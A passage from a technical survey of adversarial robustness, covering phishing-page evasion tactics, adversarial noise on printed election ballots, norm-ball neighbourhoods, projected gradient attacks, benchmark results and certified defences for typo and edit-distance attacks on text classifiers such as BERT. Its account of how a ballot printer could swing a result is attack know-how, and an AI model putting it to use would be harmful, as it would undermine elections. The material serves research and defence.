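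They then studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector, which analyses images of web pages, had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most frequent tactics, some of which occurred together on one page, were these:

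| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Such changes require no access to the model, and many are visible. A phishing page only has to look convincing enough for a victim to type in a password, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how anyone made these pages. Their sample also leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted, which would include the most successful attacks. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it provides little evidence of how rare sophisticated ones are.

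Other attackers keep the classifier from seeing the harmful content. *PhishLumos* (2025) analyses phishing addresses that Japan's national incident response team verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated tools often failed to retrieve the phishing content. In the paper's breakdown, the site showed the tool a different page or redirected it in 38.8% of cases, was unreachable or blocked the tool in 37.6%, and presented ambiguous content in the remaining 23.5%. A neighbourhood of altered screenshots leaves out most of this behaviour.

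Real systems also contain more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam in four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, illegitimate accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. Most research on evasion concerns the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four, and usually cannot tell which one blocked an attempt. The first layer also blocks the long series of rapid queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

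Attackers prefer simple methods largely because they cost less. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that computing an adversarial example is not the expensive part. Criminals need a tool that produces many different attacks with no common signature, and building one takes engineering. If such a tool became cheap, the evidence from 2022 would be a poor guide to what attackers do next.

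Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished on day 12.

The rarity of recorded attacks is weak evidence that systems can resist them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how a system in use can be attacked by changing just a few bytes in a file. Like Gilmer and colleagues, it calls for researchers to look for real systems and develop attacks that cause a specific harm. The field has been slow to do so. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested on images, and only 20% experimented on real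 systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks still concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about tampered training data and stolen models.

### A worked case: printed ballots

Two studies from 2026 derive a neighbourhood from a specific attack on an election. Most US elections use paper ballots where voters fill in a bubble beside a name, and researchers have proposed using machine-learning models to classify each bubble as filled or empty. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls a ballot printer and wants candidate A to beat candidate B. The attacker uses the printer to add faint noise to A's empty bubble so that the model classifies it as filled. The attacker cannot alter a ballot after it leaves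 the printer.

The attacker has to start from the ballot's layout, and voters must not suspect that anyone has marked or tampered with the bubble. Voters have no clean copy of the ballot, so strictly the input only has to be non-suspicious, although they can compare the bubble with the other candidates' bubbles. This case is closer than the stop sign to the usual rules, which allow small changes to a given image. It is still hypothetical, because US elections have not fully adopted such classifiers.

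Kamal and colleagues calculate how many ballots the attacker must alter. Let p_b be the share of voters who choose B, Δ the lead of B over A, and p_c the share of ballots with an altered bubble. If the voter chose A, the alteration makes no difference. If the voter chose nobody, A gains a vote. If the voter chose B, the ballot appears to have two votes, and the study assumes that officials discard it. The expected lead of B becomes

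Δ − p_c (1 + Δ − p_b)

Suppose that B has 50% support, A has 48% and 2% of voters choose neither. The bracket equals 0.52, so altering 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%, of the ballots eliminates B's expected lead. With 100,000 voters, a 95% chance of victory for A requires altering about 4.8%. Around 2,400 of these ballots would show two votes, and officials might well investigate. These figures assume that the classifier misreads every altered bubble. If it misread only half, the attacker would need to alter about twice as many ballots.

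To set the budgets, six US election security experts looked at printed examples with different amounts of noise and chose the levels they considered undetectable. They did this for four classifiers: a simple linear model (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a transformer (CaiT). Kamal and colleagues adopted the most common choice for each norm:

- l-infinity: 16 steps out of 255 per pixel;
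- l1, which limits the sum of all changes: 20, with pixel values from 0 to 1;
- l2: a length of 2;
- l0, which limits the number of changed pixels: 1.

The experts disagreed considerably, which a single budget per norm does not show. Only 10 of the 24 choices for l-infinity were 16 steps. For CaiT, every expert chose 4 or 8 steps for l-infinity and 2 or 4 for l1, far below the adopted values, so the CaiT results under these two norms include noise stronger than any expert had accepted. The l2 budget is easier to defend because four of the six experts chose 2 or more.

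US voting standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary, so Kamal and colleagues inferred that an attacker could know the classifier's parameters. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption but kept the same budgets. Some of its attackers see only the classifier's answers, and others also see its probabilities. A third kind trains a substitute model on the answers and attacks that, hoping the same noise will fool the original.

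Both teams printed and scanned their adversarial examples, then cleaned the scans with a second network before classifying them. The table gives attack accuracy in percent, first for the digital image and then after printing. Each row for a black-box attacker shows one attack.

| Attacker's knowledge | Norm | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | l-infinity | 50.0 → 58.3 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 50.0 → 54.0 |
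| Parameters | l1 | 50.0 → 60.3 | 50.0 → 70.8 | 0.0 → 97.1 | 49.9 → 50.1 |
| Parameters | l2 | 50.0 → 55.2 | 0.0 → 94.6 | 0.0 → 98.9 | 49.8 → 50.3 |
| Parameters | l0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 88.9 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Probabilities | l-infinity | 50.0 → 87.2 | 49.6 → 100.0 | 0.4 → 100.0 | 50.0 → 89.6 |
| Answers only | l-infinity | 50.0 → 71.4 | 49.8 → 100.0 | 27.0 → 100.0 | 49.4 → 68.6 |
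| Substitute model | l1 | 99.2 → 93.4 | 82.0 → 56.0 | 93.8 → 60.4 | 100.0 → 82.0 |

Half of the test images show empty bubbles and half show filled ones. Kamal and colleagues observed that classifiers often misread all the empty bubbles and none of the filled ones. This attacker only needs to make empty bubbles look filled, so an accuracy of 50% can mean the attack succeeded completely.

When the attacker knows all of a classifier's parameters, l2 and l-infinity attacks do the most damage on digital images, but l1 attacks do the most damage on printed ones, except against the linear classifier. ResNet-20 is an exception to the rule that a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against realistic attackers. Under the l-infinity attack, it misclassifies every digital image but none of the printed ones, because an attacker who must print the image cannot deliver exact pixel values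 to the classifier.

These accuracies may still overstate robustness. Gilmer and colleagues call it *hardness inversion* when a model seems more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one, and they treat it as a sign of incomplete testing. It appears when the two ballot studies are compared. Under l1 attacks on printed ballots, ResNet-20 is 97.1% accurate against an attacker who knows its parameters but 60.4% accurate against one who has only a substitute model. The comparison is rough, since each team trained its own classifiers. The gap is likely because Acharya and colleagues trained the substitute on printed and scanned bubbles, which fitted the attack to the printing process. An attacker who knew the parameters could make the same adjustment, and would probably lower accuracy more than the white-box figures for printed ballots suggest.

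## Norm balls

The ballot studies limited a printer's noise under four norms, with a separate budget for each. A *norm* measures the size of a change, and the *norm ball* of radius ε around an input x contains every input that differs from x by at most ε. Most research on images uses norm balls as neighbourhoods. The choice of norm matters as much as the radius, since a network may resist attacks on two thirds of its test images under one norm and on fewer than a tenth under another.

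### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose that an image x is a list of n values between 0 and 1, and that an attacker replaces it with z. The change δ = z − x is then a list of n differences, and there are four usual measures of its size:

- l-infinity, the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|;
- l2, the straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²);
- l1, the sum of all the differences, Σ |δᵢ|;
- l0, the number of values that differ at all.

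The l1 and l2 norms belong to the family ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and l-infinity is its limit as p grows. l0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ doesn't change the number of nonzero entries. Under all four measures, z must also be a valid image, with values between 0 and 1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for 3,072 values in total. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 1/255 is one step. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The table shows what an attacker can do with each budget by concentrating it or spreading it evenly. The l0 budget of 12 is only for illustration.

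| Norm and budget | Concentrated on few values | Spread evenly over all 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps per value | 8 steps per value |
| l2, 0.5 | 127.5 steps on one value | 2.3 steps per value |
| l1, 12 | Up to 255 steps on each of 12 values | 1 step per value |
| l0, 12 | Up to 255 steps on each of 12 values | Not allowed |

An l-infinity ball lets the attacker change every pixel in an image slightly, but no pixel by much. An l0 ball lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. The l1 and l2 balls allow either a few larger changes or many small ones, but the l2 norm gives more weight to large changes in individual pixels.

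The usual l-infinity and l2 balls overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 size of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. But the l2 ball includes a change of 127/255 to a single value, which the l-infinity ball excludes. An l2 ball would need a radius of about 1.74 to contain the entire l-infinity ball, and it would then also allow an attacker to turn one black pixel white, since changing three values from 0 to 1 has an l2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73.

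### The worst shift of a linear score

A linear classifier shows how much damage each ball allows. It computes a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and answers according to whether the score is positive. A change δ shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. The attacker's best strategy depends on the norm:

- Under l-infinity, every value can move by the full budget ε. The attacker moves each one in whichever direction hurts, for a total shift of ε Σ |wᵢ|.
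- Under l1, moving value i by one unit shifts the score by |wᵢ|. The attacker spends everything on the value with the largest weight, for a shift of ε max |wᵢ|.
- Under l2, the attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its weight, for a shift of ε √(Σ wᵢ²).

For a linear model, the largest shift in output that a perturbation can cause is the perturbation budget times the *dual norm* of the weights. The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l-infinity are each other's duals and l2 is its own.

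Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01. Their l1 norm is 30.72, their l2 norm is 0.554 and their l-infinity norm is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the worst shift for another classifier, whose only nonzero weight is 0.554.

| Norm and budget | Calculation for equal weights | Worst shift, equal weights | Worst shift, single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 × 30.72 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
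| l2, 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.554 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| l1, 12 | 12 × 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The formula gives 6.65 for the last entry, but no value can move by more than 1, so the shift is at most 0.55. The other figures assume that the values have room to move. A value already at 0, for example, cannot go lower.

Changes in the l-infinity ball do the most damage to a classifier with equal weights, because thousands of tiny shifts add up, and the least to a classifier with a single weight. If the score on some image is 0.5, the classifier with equal weights is right on the entire l1 and l2 balls but can fail within the l-infinity ball, while the classifier with a single weight is right on the entire l2 and l-infinity balls but can fail within the l1 ball.

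### Why norm balls became standard

Norm balls are convenient because a norm and a budget define the whole neighbourhood. Two laboratories can therefore test against the same set, and anyone can check whether an altered image belongs to it. Norm balls also suit the field's two main tools, gradient-based attacks and robustness proofs.

For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula can itself prove robustness. For a neural network, a verifier can still use the shape of the ball. An l-infinity ball gives each input value its own interval, which the verifier can carry through the network layer by layer. For l2, researchers often use *randomised smoothing*, which Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits to Cohen and colleagues. This method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p > 1/2 under noise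 of standard deviation σ, no change with l2 norm below σ Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the certified radius is about 0.5.

Researchers first used norm balls because they were convenient, then kept using them partly out of habit. RobustBench started with l-infinity and l2 because they were the most studied, and its website listed plans to add sets other than norm balls. The website also gave reasons to study norm balls that were unrelated to security, such as producing networks that are easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks. In July 2026, the four tracks that Bunzel analysed still used only l-infinity and l2.

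### One projected gradient step

Researchers call the inner search of adversarial training *projected gradient descent*, although it climbs the loss. For l-infinity, one step is

new z = Π( z + α · sign(gradient of the loss at z) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π replaces its argument with the nearest point in the neighbourhood. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The table shows how one step changes four colour values on the scale from 0 to 255.

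| Original value | Current value | Sign of gradient | After moving | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 200 | 194 | + | 196 | 196 |
| 50 | 43 | − | 41 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 |

A positive gradient means raising the value would raise the loss. The projection changes 109 to 108 and 41 to 42 because both had moved more than 8 from their original values, and it raises −1 to 0 because no colour value can be negative. The attack then computes a new gradient and repeats the step, often ten times or more.

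The sign in the formula comes from the dual-norm calculation. Near the current image, the loss is roughly linear with the gradient as its weights, so the most damaging small l-infinity change moves every value by the same amount, in the direction of the sign of the gradient at that value. An l2 attack moves along the gradient itself, and if the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

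The l1 projection takes slightly more work. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, describe it as subtracting the same amount λ from the size of every difference and replacing any negative result with zero. A numerical search finds the λ that meets the budget. If the differences are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and the budget is 1, then λ = 0.15 and the projected differences are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Because the projection sets small differences to zero, l1 attacks tend to alter few values, though this is only one reason.

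Norms between l1 and l2 have no such simple projection. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) uses a *Frank–Wolfe* method for them. Each step finds the point in the ball that would be worst if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. The ball is convex when p is at least 1, so these steps stay inside it without projection.

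### Must an l1 attack be concentrated?

An l1 budget limits the total change but not how it is spread across values. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues studied how well l1 attacks work when no single value may change by much. They kept the l1 budget at 4 for small images and 20 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and capped the change to each value at c. The neighbourhood is then the part of an l1 ball that lies inside an l-infinity ball of radius c.

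Three attacks were run on six ordinary networks, with the cap on the change to each value tightened from 255 steps, which is no restriction, to 2. In all 18 combinations, some cap of 32 steps or fewer preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. At the tightest such cap, the median peak change was 80% smaller, and the change covered almost three times as many values. Coverage here is the squared l1 size divided by the squared l2 size, which equals k when k values change equally. One attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4 steps.

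This fits the linear example with equal weights, where an l1 attacker can spread the budget without weakening the attack. The specks typical of l1 attacks therefore seem to come mostly from how the algorithms search, at least against undefended networks.

Results varied more among defended networks. For a network trained to withstand l1 changes, the strongest attack tested retained 96.6% of its success with a cap of 32 steps. For two networks trained against l-infinity changes, the same attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. A plausible reason is that these networks had learned to resist faint noise, so the attack needed specks to succeed. A weaker attack on one of them did well even with a cap of 4 steps, but it had succeeded on only 6.0% of images without a cap.

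An attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues ran one attack without a cap and then clipped every difference to at most 16 steps, it succeeded on only 3.8% of images. Projecting the image back within the cap after every iteration raised this to 91.9%, because the attack could compensate for the lost change by altering other values.

Some attacks did better with a cap. One succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32 steps. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed changes that would have worked. On another network, running the attack five times instead of once narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

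Duhme and colleagues attacked nine network architectures on four image collections, using lp norms with p from 1 to 2. They measured how sparse the changes were (concentrated on few values) and how smooth (varying gradually across the image). Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave a better compromise between sparsity and smoothness than l1 or l2. They treated both properties as signs that a change is hard to see, but did not test this on people.

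### Choosing the budget

Most researchers take the budget from earlier papers. Talluri traces the l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to Mądry and colleagues, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls it standard. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) still uses it for three image datasets. The convention makes results comparable over many years, but it doesn't explain why the budget should be 8/255 rather than 6/255 or 12/255.

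Budgets also do not carry over between image sizes. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, but 12.2 on the 224 × 224 pixel images that many ImageNet networks use. The usual ImageNet budgets are 4/255 for l-infinity, 3 for l2 and 40 for l1.

Another approach is to look at altered images and choose a budget at which the change is hard to see. Duhme and colleagues write that researchers often choose the budget arbitrarily and then justify it this way. Having election experts judge printed ballots was more systematic, though the experts disagreed widely.

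A budget can also be set by measuring how often attacks on a model succeed. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) studied tabular data, such as credit records, where nobody can judge a change by eye. As far as they knew, earlier work had chosen the budget for each dataset arbitrarily. Their procedure trains an ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and searches for the l-infinity budget at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the records that the forest classifies correctly. If the forest is right on 90% of unaltered records, the search looks for a budget that lowers robust accuracy to 81%. They kept the target low because detectors are likely to flag larger changes.

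Duhme and colleagues instead increased the budget until accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, separately for each network, image collection and norm. This let them compare the shapes of equally successful attacks, but it could not rank defences, because every network would keep the same third of its accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the budget on one undefended model and using it to test all the defended ones. But a tuned budget still depends on how fragile a model is, and it may allow more or less than an attacker can do.

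### Robustness at every budget

Researchers can avoid relying on one budget by reporting a *robustness-perturbation curve*, which gives robust accuracy for every budget:

ρ(ε) = share of inputs whose smallest error-causing change is larger than ε

The curve gives standard accuracy at ε = 0. In the earlier example of four points on a line, it starts at 100% and drops to 50% at a distance of 0.5, 25% at 1.5 and 0% at 2.5. For a neural network, attacks give only an upper bound on the curve, as they do on accuracy at a single budget.

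Scionis and colleagues measured curves for 30 defended networks, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. Under l2, the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks depended on the budget. At the customary budget of 0.5, a network trained against l-infinity changes classified 70.3% of images correctly under attack, compared with 58.9% for one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together. At larger budgets, the network trained for several norms was more accurate, which a leaderboard that tests only at 0.5 would not show.

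Networks' robustness rankings often change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues reran RobustBench's AutoAttack at ten l2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under l-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

A curve covers every budget but only one norm. The next table gives attack accuracy in percent for five of the CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budgets.

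| Trained against | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 66.7 | 62.7 | 7.8 |
| l2 | 44.0 | 77.1 | 43.6 |
| l1 | 35.7 | 62.2 | 51.7 |
| l0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 36.0 | 58.9 | 40.3 |

The network trained against l-infinity changes does best in the first column but scores only 7.8% under l1. The network trained against l0 changes fails almost completely here, although it ranks first when the attacker may alter only a few values. Even training for three norms at once does not give the best result in any column.

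To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each network's curve with the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most resistant network for each image. By this measure, the two networks that changed places under l2 are nearly equal, at 60.4% for the one trained for three norms and 59.5% for the other. The area is also somewhat arbitrary, because it weights every budget equally until the ideal curve reaches zero, and some of those budgets may be large enough to change what the image shows. If an attacker's limit is known, the height of the curve at that limit is more useful than the area.

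### Current benchmark standings

RobustBench is still the usual reference for image classifiers, although when Bunzel examined it in July 2026, its newest entry was from 2024. The table shows the highest AutoAttack accuracy Bunzel found in each track. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Norm and budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
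| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. The leaderboard's own order is different. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity. The orders probably differ because RobustBench, as Croce and colleagues explain, supplements AutoAttack with attacks designed for particular defences, which can lower a network's score.

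In November 2020, the best CIFAR-10 results on the site were 65.87% for l-infinity and 80.53% for l2, at the same budgets as today. The best AutoAttack figures have since risen by about 9 points for l-infinity and 7 for l2. A larger l2 budget would lower the l2 score, so the higher l2 score does not mean that l2 robustness is closer to being solved.

None of the four tracks covers l1 or l0 perturbations. Of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested, the best kept 51.7% accuracy against perturbations with an l1 norm of up to 12. Their tests did not include the MeanSparse networks.

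## Typos, edit distance and word substitution

An attacker can raise a colour value in a photograph by one step out of 255 without visibly changing the image. Text has no comparable small step. There is nothing between "cat" and "cut", and a reader can see the difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable.

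Norms also compare two inputs position by position, which works badly for text. Typing an extra "a" in front of "prize" changes the letter in all five original positions and leaves the two strings with different lengths. For these reasons, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) used edit distance instead of norms for sequences in *RS-Del*, a paper mainly about malware.

### Edit distance

The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. In the most common version, *Levenshtein distance*, an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it by a rule that works through both strings from the left:

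- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both strings start with the same character, remove it from both and continue.
- Otherwise, count one edit and remove the first character of the first string (a deletion), of the second string (an insertion) or of both (a substitution), whichever gives the smallest total.

The edit distance between "prize" and "prices" is two. Both words start with "pri", so only "ze" and "ces" need comparing. Substituting c for z leaves "e" and "es", which are one insertion apart, for a total of two edits. Starting with a deletion or an insertion instead gives a total of three. Some versions of edit distance also count a swap of adjacent characters as one edit, which reduces the distance between "form" and "from" from two to one.

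An *edit-distance ball* of radius r contains every string within r edits of the original text. Even a ball of radius one can be large, because an edit can happen at any position and use any character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted up to 33,742 strings around a sentence from the film-review dataset SST-2, and up to 85,686 around a text from the news dataset AG-News. Earlier work had allowed only substitutions by nearby keys on the keyboard, which gave at most 206 and 722 strings respectively.

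Some attackers can edit a text in only one direction. A spammer who can only add words, for example, can turn a short message into a longer one but not the reverse. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the spam filter's certificate must then cover deletions, even though the attacker makes insertions. This is because the deployed filter receives only the altered message, and the original is one of the texts that deleting words from it would produce.

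### A budget for the string or for each word

A limit on edits to the whole string lets an attacker make every edit in one word, and three edits are enough to turn "bad" into "good". A separate limit for each word prevents this but lets the attacker alter every word at once. The whole-string limit resembles an l1 ball, where an attacker can concentrate the change in one value, and the per-word limit resembles an l-infinity ball, where each value has its own limit.

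Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit each word at most once, by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting or substituting a character, or swapping two adjacent characters. The first and last characters must stay the same, a condition based on studies of how people read misspelled words. The next table gives the number of different results for the sentence "the movie was miserable".

| Word | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions | Swaps | Unchanged | Total |
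|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 101 | 3 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 201 | 7 | 175 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

The attacker chooses a version of each word independently, so the neighbourhood is a product set with 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 members. If the attacker could alter at most one of the four words, the neighbourhood would have 725 members, and with at most two it would have 164,843.

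If each word can be altered independently, the number of possible versions of a text grows exponentially with its length. It grows much more slowly if the number of altered words has a fixed limit. For SST-2 reviews, Jones and colleagues report an average of 10^97 versions when any number of words can be altered, compared with 5 million under the two-word limit that Pruthi and colleagues used in 2019. The longest reviews probably account for most of the 10^97 average.

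Few of these versions would mislead a human reader, though the rule does allow "friend" to become "fiend", which could alter the correct answer.

### Giving words and their typos the same code

No one can test a classifier on 10^97 versions of a review. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem with *robust encodings*, which convert each word to a code before it reaches the classifier. An encoding only has to give a word and its typos the same code, even if other words share that code, whereas a spelling corrector has to identify the word the writer meant.

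The researchers started with 100,000 frequent English words and linked any two that can produce the same typo. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. They then grouped the words into clusters and used the most frequent word in each cluster as its code. A typo that is not in the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it, so "aut" is treated as "at". Any other unknown string gets a special code.

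The clusters have to balance *stability*, which means that a word's typos lead to as few different codes as possible, with *fidelity*, which means that different words keep different codes. Putting all words in one cluster gives perfect stability, but the classifier cannot tell sentences of the same length apart. Fidelity is perfect when each word has its own code, but an attacker can then often change a word's code with one typo.

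The simplest method puts all linked words in the same cluster, including those linked only through other words. This maximises stability, but it merges "at" with "about", which share no typo, because each shares one with the rare word "abet". A second method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that most improve

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

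Stab is minus the frequency-weighted average number of codes that a word's versions can be mapped to. Fid is minus a frequency-weighted penalty for merging words. If two words make up 90% and 10% of a cluster's occurrences, the penalty for that cluster is 0.18 times its total frequency, but if they are equally common, it is 0.5 times. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones, which harms the classifier less. The researchers set γ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2 development data.

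Robust accuracy can then be calculated by enumerating each sentence's possible encodings. If 18 words in a 20-word sentence can reach only one code each and the other two can reach two each, the allowed versions of the sentence have four possible encodings. The classifier is robust on the sentence if it is right on all four. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the SST-2 reviews had a single encoding, as did 25% of the examples in RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers counted a sentence as a failure if it had more than 10,000 encodings, which happened for 0.009% of test examples.

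They combined the encodings with BERT, a pretrained language model, and averaged the results over six language tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Linked words" is the simplest clustering method. The attack is a heuristic search that tries only a few typos per word.

| System | Standard | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | Not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | Not computable |
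| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | Not computable |
| BERT, linked words | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT, agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

For the last system, the attack missed errors on 2.1% of examples. It may have missed many more for the first three, so their robust accuracy could be far below their accuracy under attack.

The agglomerative encodings also outperformed an earlier defence, the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, despite facing a larger neighbourhood. On SST-2, the encodings were 80.7% accurate when the attacker could put a typo in every word, while the corrector was 75.0% accurate against a single typo in the whole review. The larger neighbourhood contains every version with one typo, so the encodings must be at least 80.7% accurate on the smaller one too.

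On each of the six tasks, an attacker who could alter only four words did as much damage as one who could alter them all, so the size of the set is a poor guide to its difficulty here. The defence lowers standard accuracy by 10.1 points on average compared with ordinary BERT, and by 15.5 points on one task. Its guarantee covers only typos that follow the rule, so it does not cover a misspelled first letter.

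For scrambled words, the encoding can be much simpler. If an attacker can rearrange the inner letters of a word but not change them, then the first letter, the alphabetically sorted inner letters and the last letter are the same in every scrambled version, so together they can serve as the word's code. With such codes, robust and standard accuracy were both 81.4%. An attack of this kind reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

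### Interval bounds for substitutions

Other methods leave the text unencoded and prove that the classifier's answer cannot change. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to synonym substitution, and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied them to typos from nearby keys. A text classifier first turns each word or character into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The verifier finds the lowest and highest value of each number over all permitted replacements, which gives a box around the original embedding. It then propagates the box through the network as it would an l-infinity ball.

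Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.6, 0.3), and its permitted replacements are "fine" at (0.4, 0.1) and "great" at (0.9, 0.2). The box runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If a classifier computes twice the first coordinate minus the second, the lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, but the lowest score among the three words is 0.7, for "fine". The bound is safe but loose, because the box also contains points that correspond to no word.

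Interval bounds suit product sets, because each word has its own box and the verifier doesn't have to list the combinations. But they need inputs of fixed length, so the usual methods exclude insertions and deletions. They also need short lists of replacements. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, if an attacker can put any character at any position, the boxes cover every string of that length, and the verifier can prove nothing. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this by building the box deeper in the network, but they first had to run part of the network on every version of the input with one change.

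According to Jones and colleagues, this method guaranteed 74.9% accuracy on SST-2 against three character substitutions. Their own encodings reached 80.7% against attacks that can put a typo in every word and can also insert or delete characters.

### Randomised deletion

RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, adapts randomised smoothing to certify robustness within an edit-distance ball. For each copy of the input, it deletes each element with probability p instead of adding noise, and it still returns the most common answer across the copies. The proof also covers insertions and substitutions, although the method only deletes.

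The reason is easiest to see for substitutions. Suppose that an attacker replaces r elements of x to make z. With probability p^r, random deletion removes all r of those elements from x, and the remainder could equally have come from z. Let μ be the share of votes for the winning class at x. At most 1 − p^r of the votes come from the other cases, so the class must keep at least this share at z:

μ − 1 + p^r

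If this is above one half, the class still wins. The certified radius is therefore

r* = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down

*CERT-ED (2024)* applies the method to text classifiers and proves that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius holds for any mixture of edits. The certificate holds only with high probability because μ is estimated from a sample of votes.

The radius cannot exceed log(1/2) / log p, even when the vote is unanimous. The table compares this limit with results for MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's bytes, on one collection of Windows programs. Without random deletion, MalConv's standard accuracy was 98.9%.

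| Share of bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
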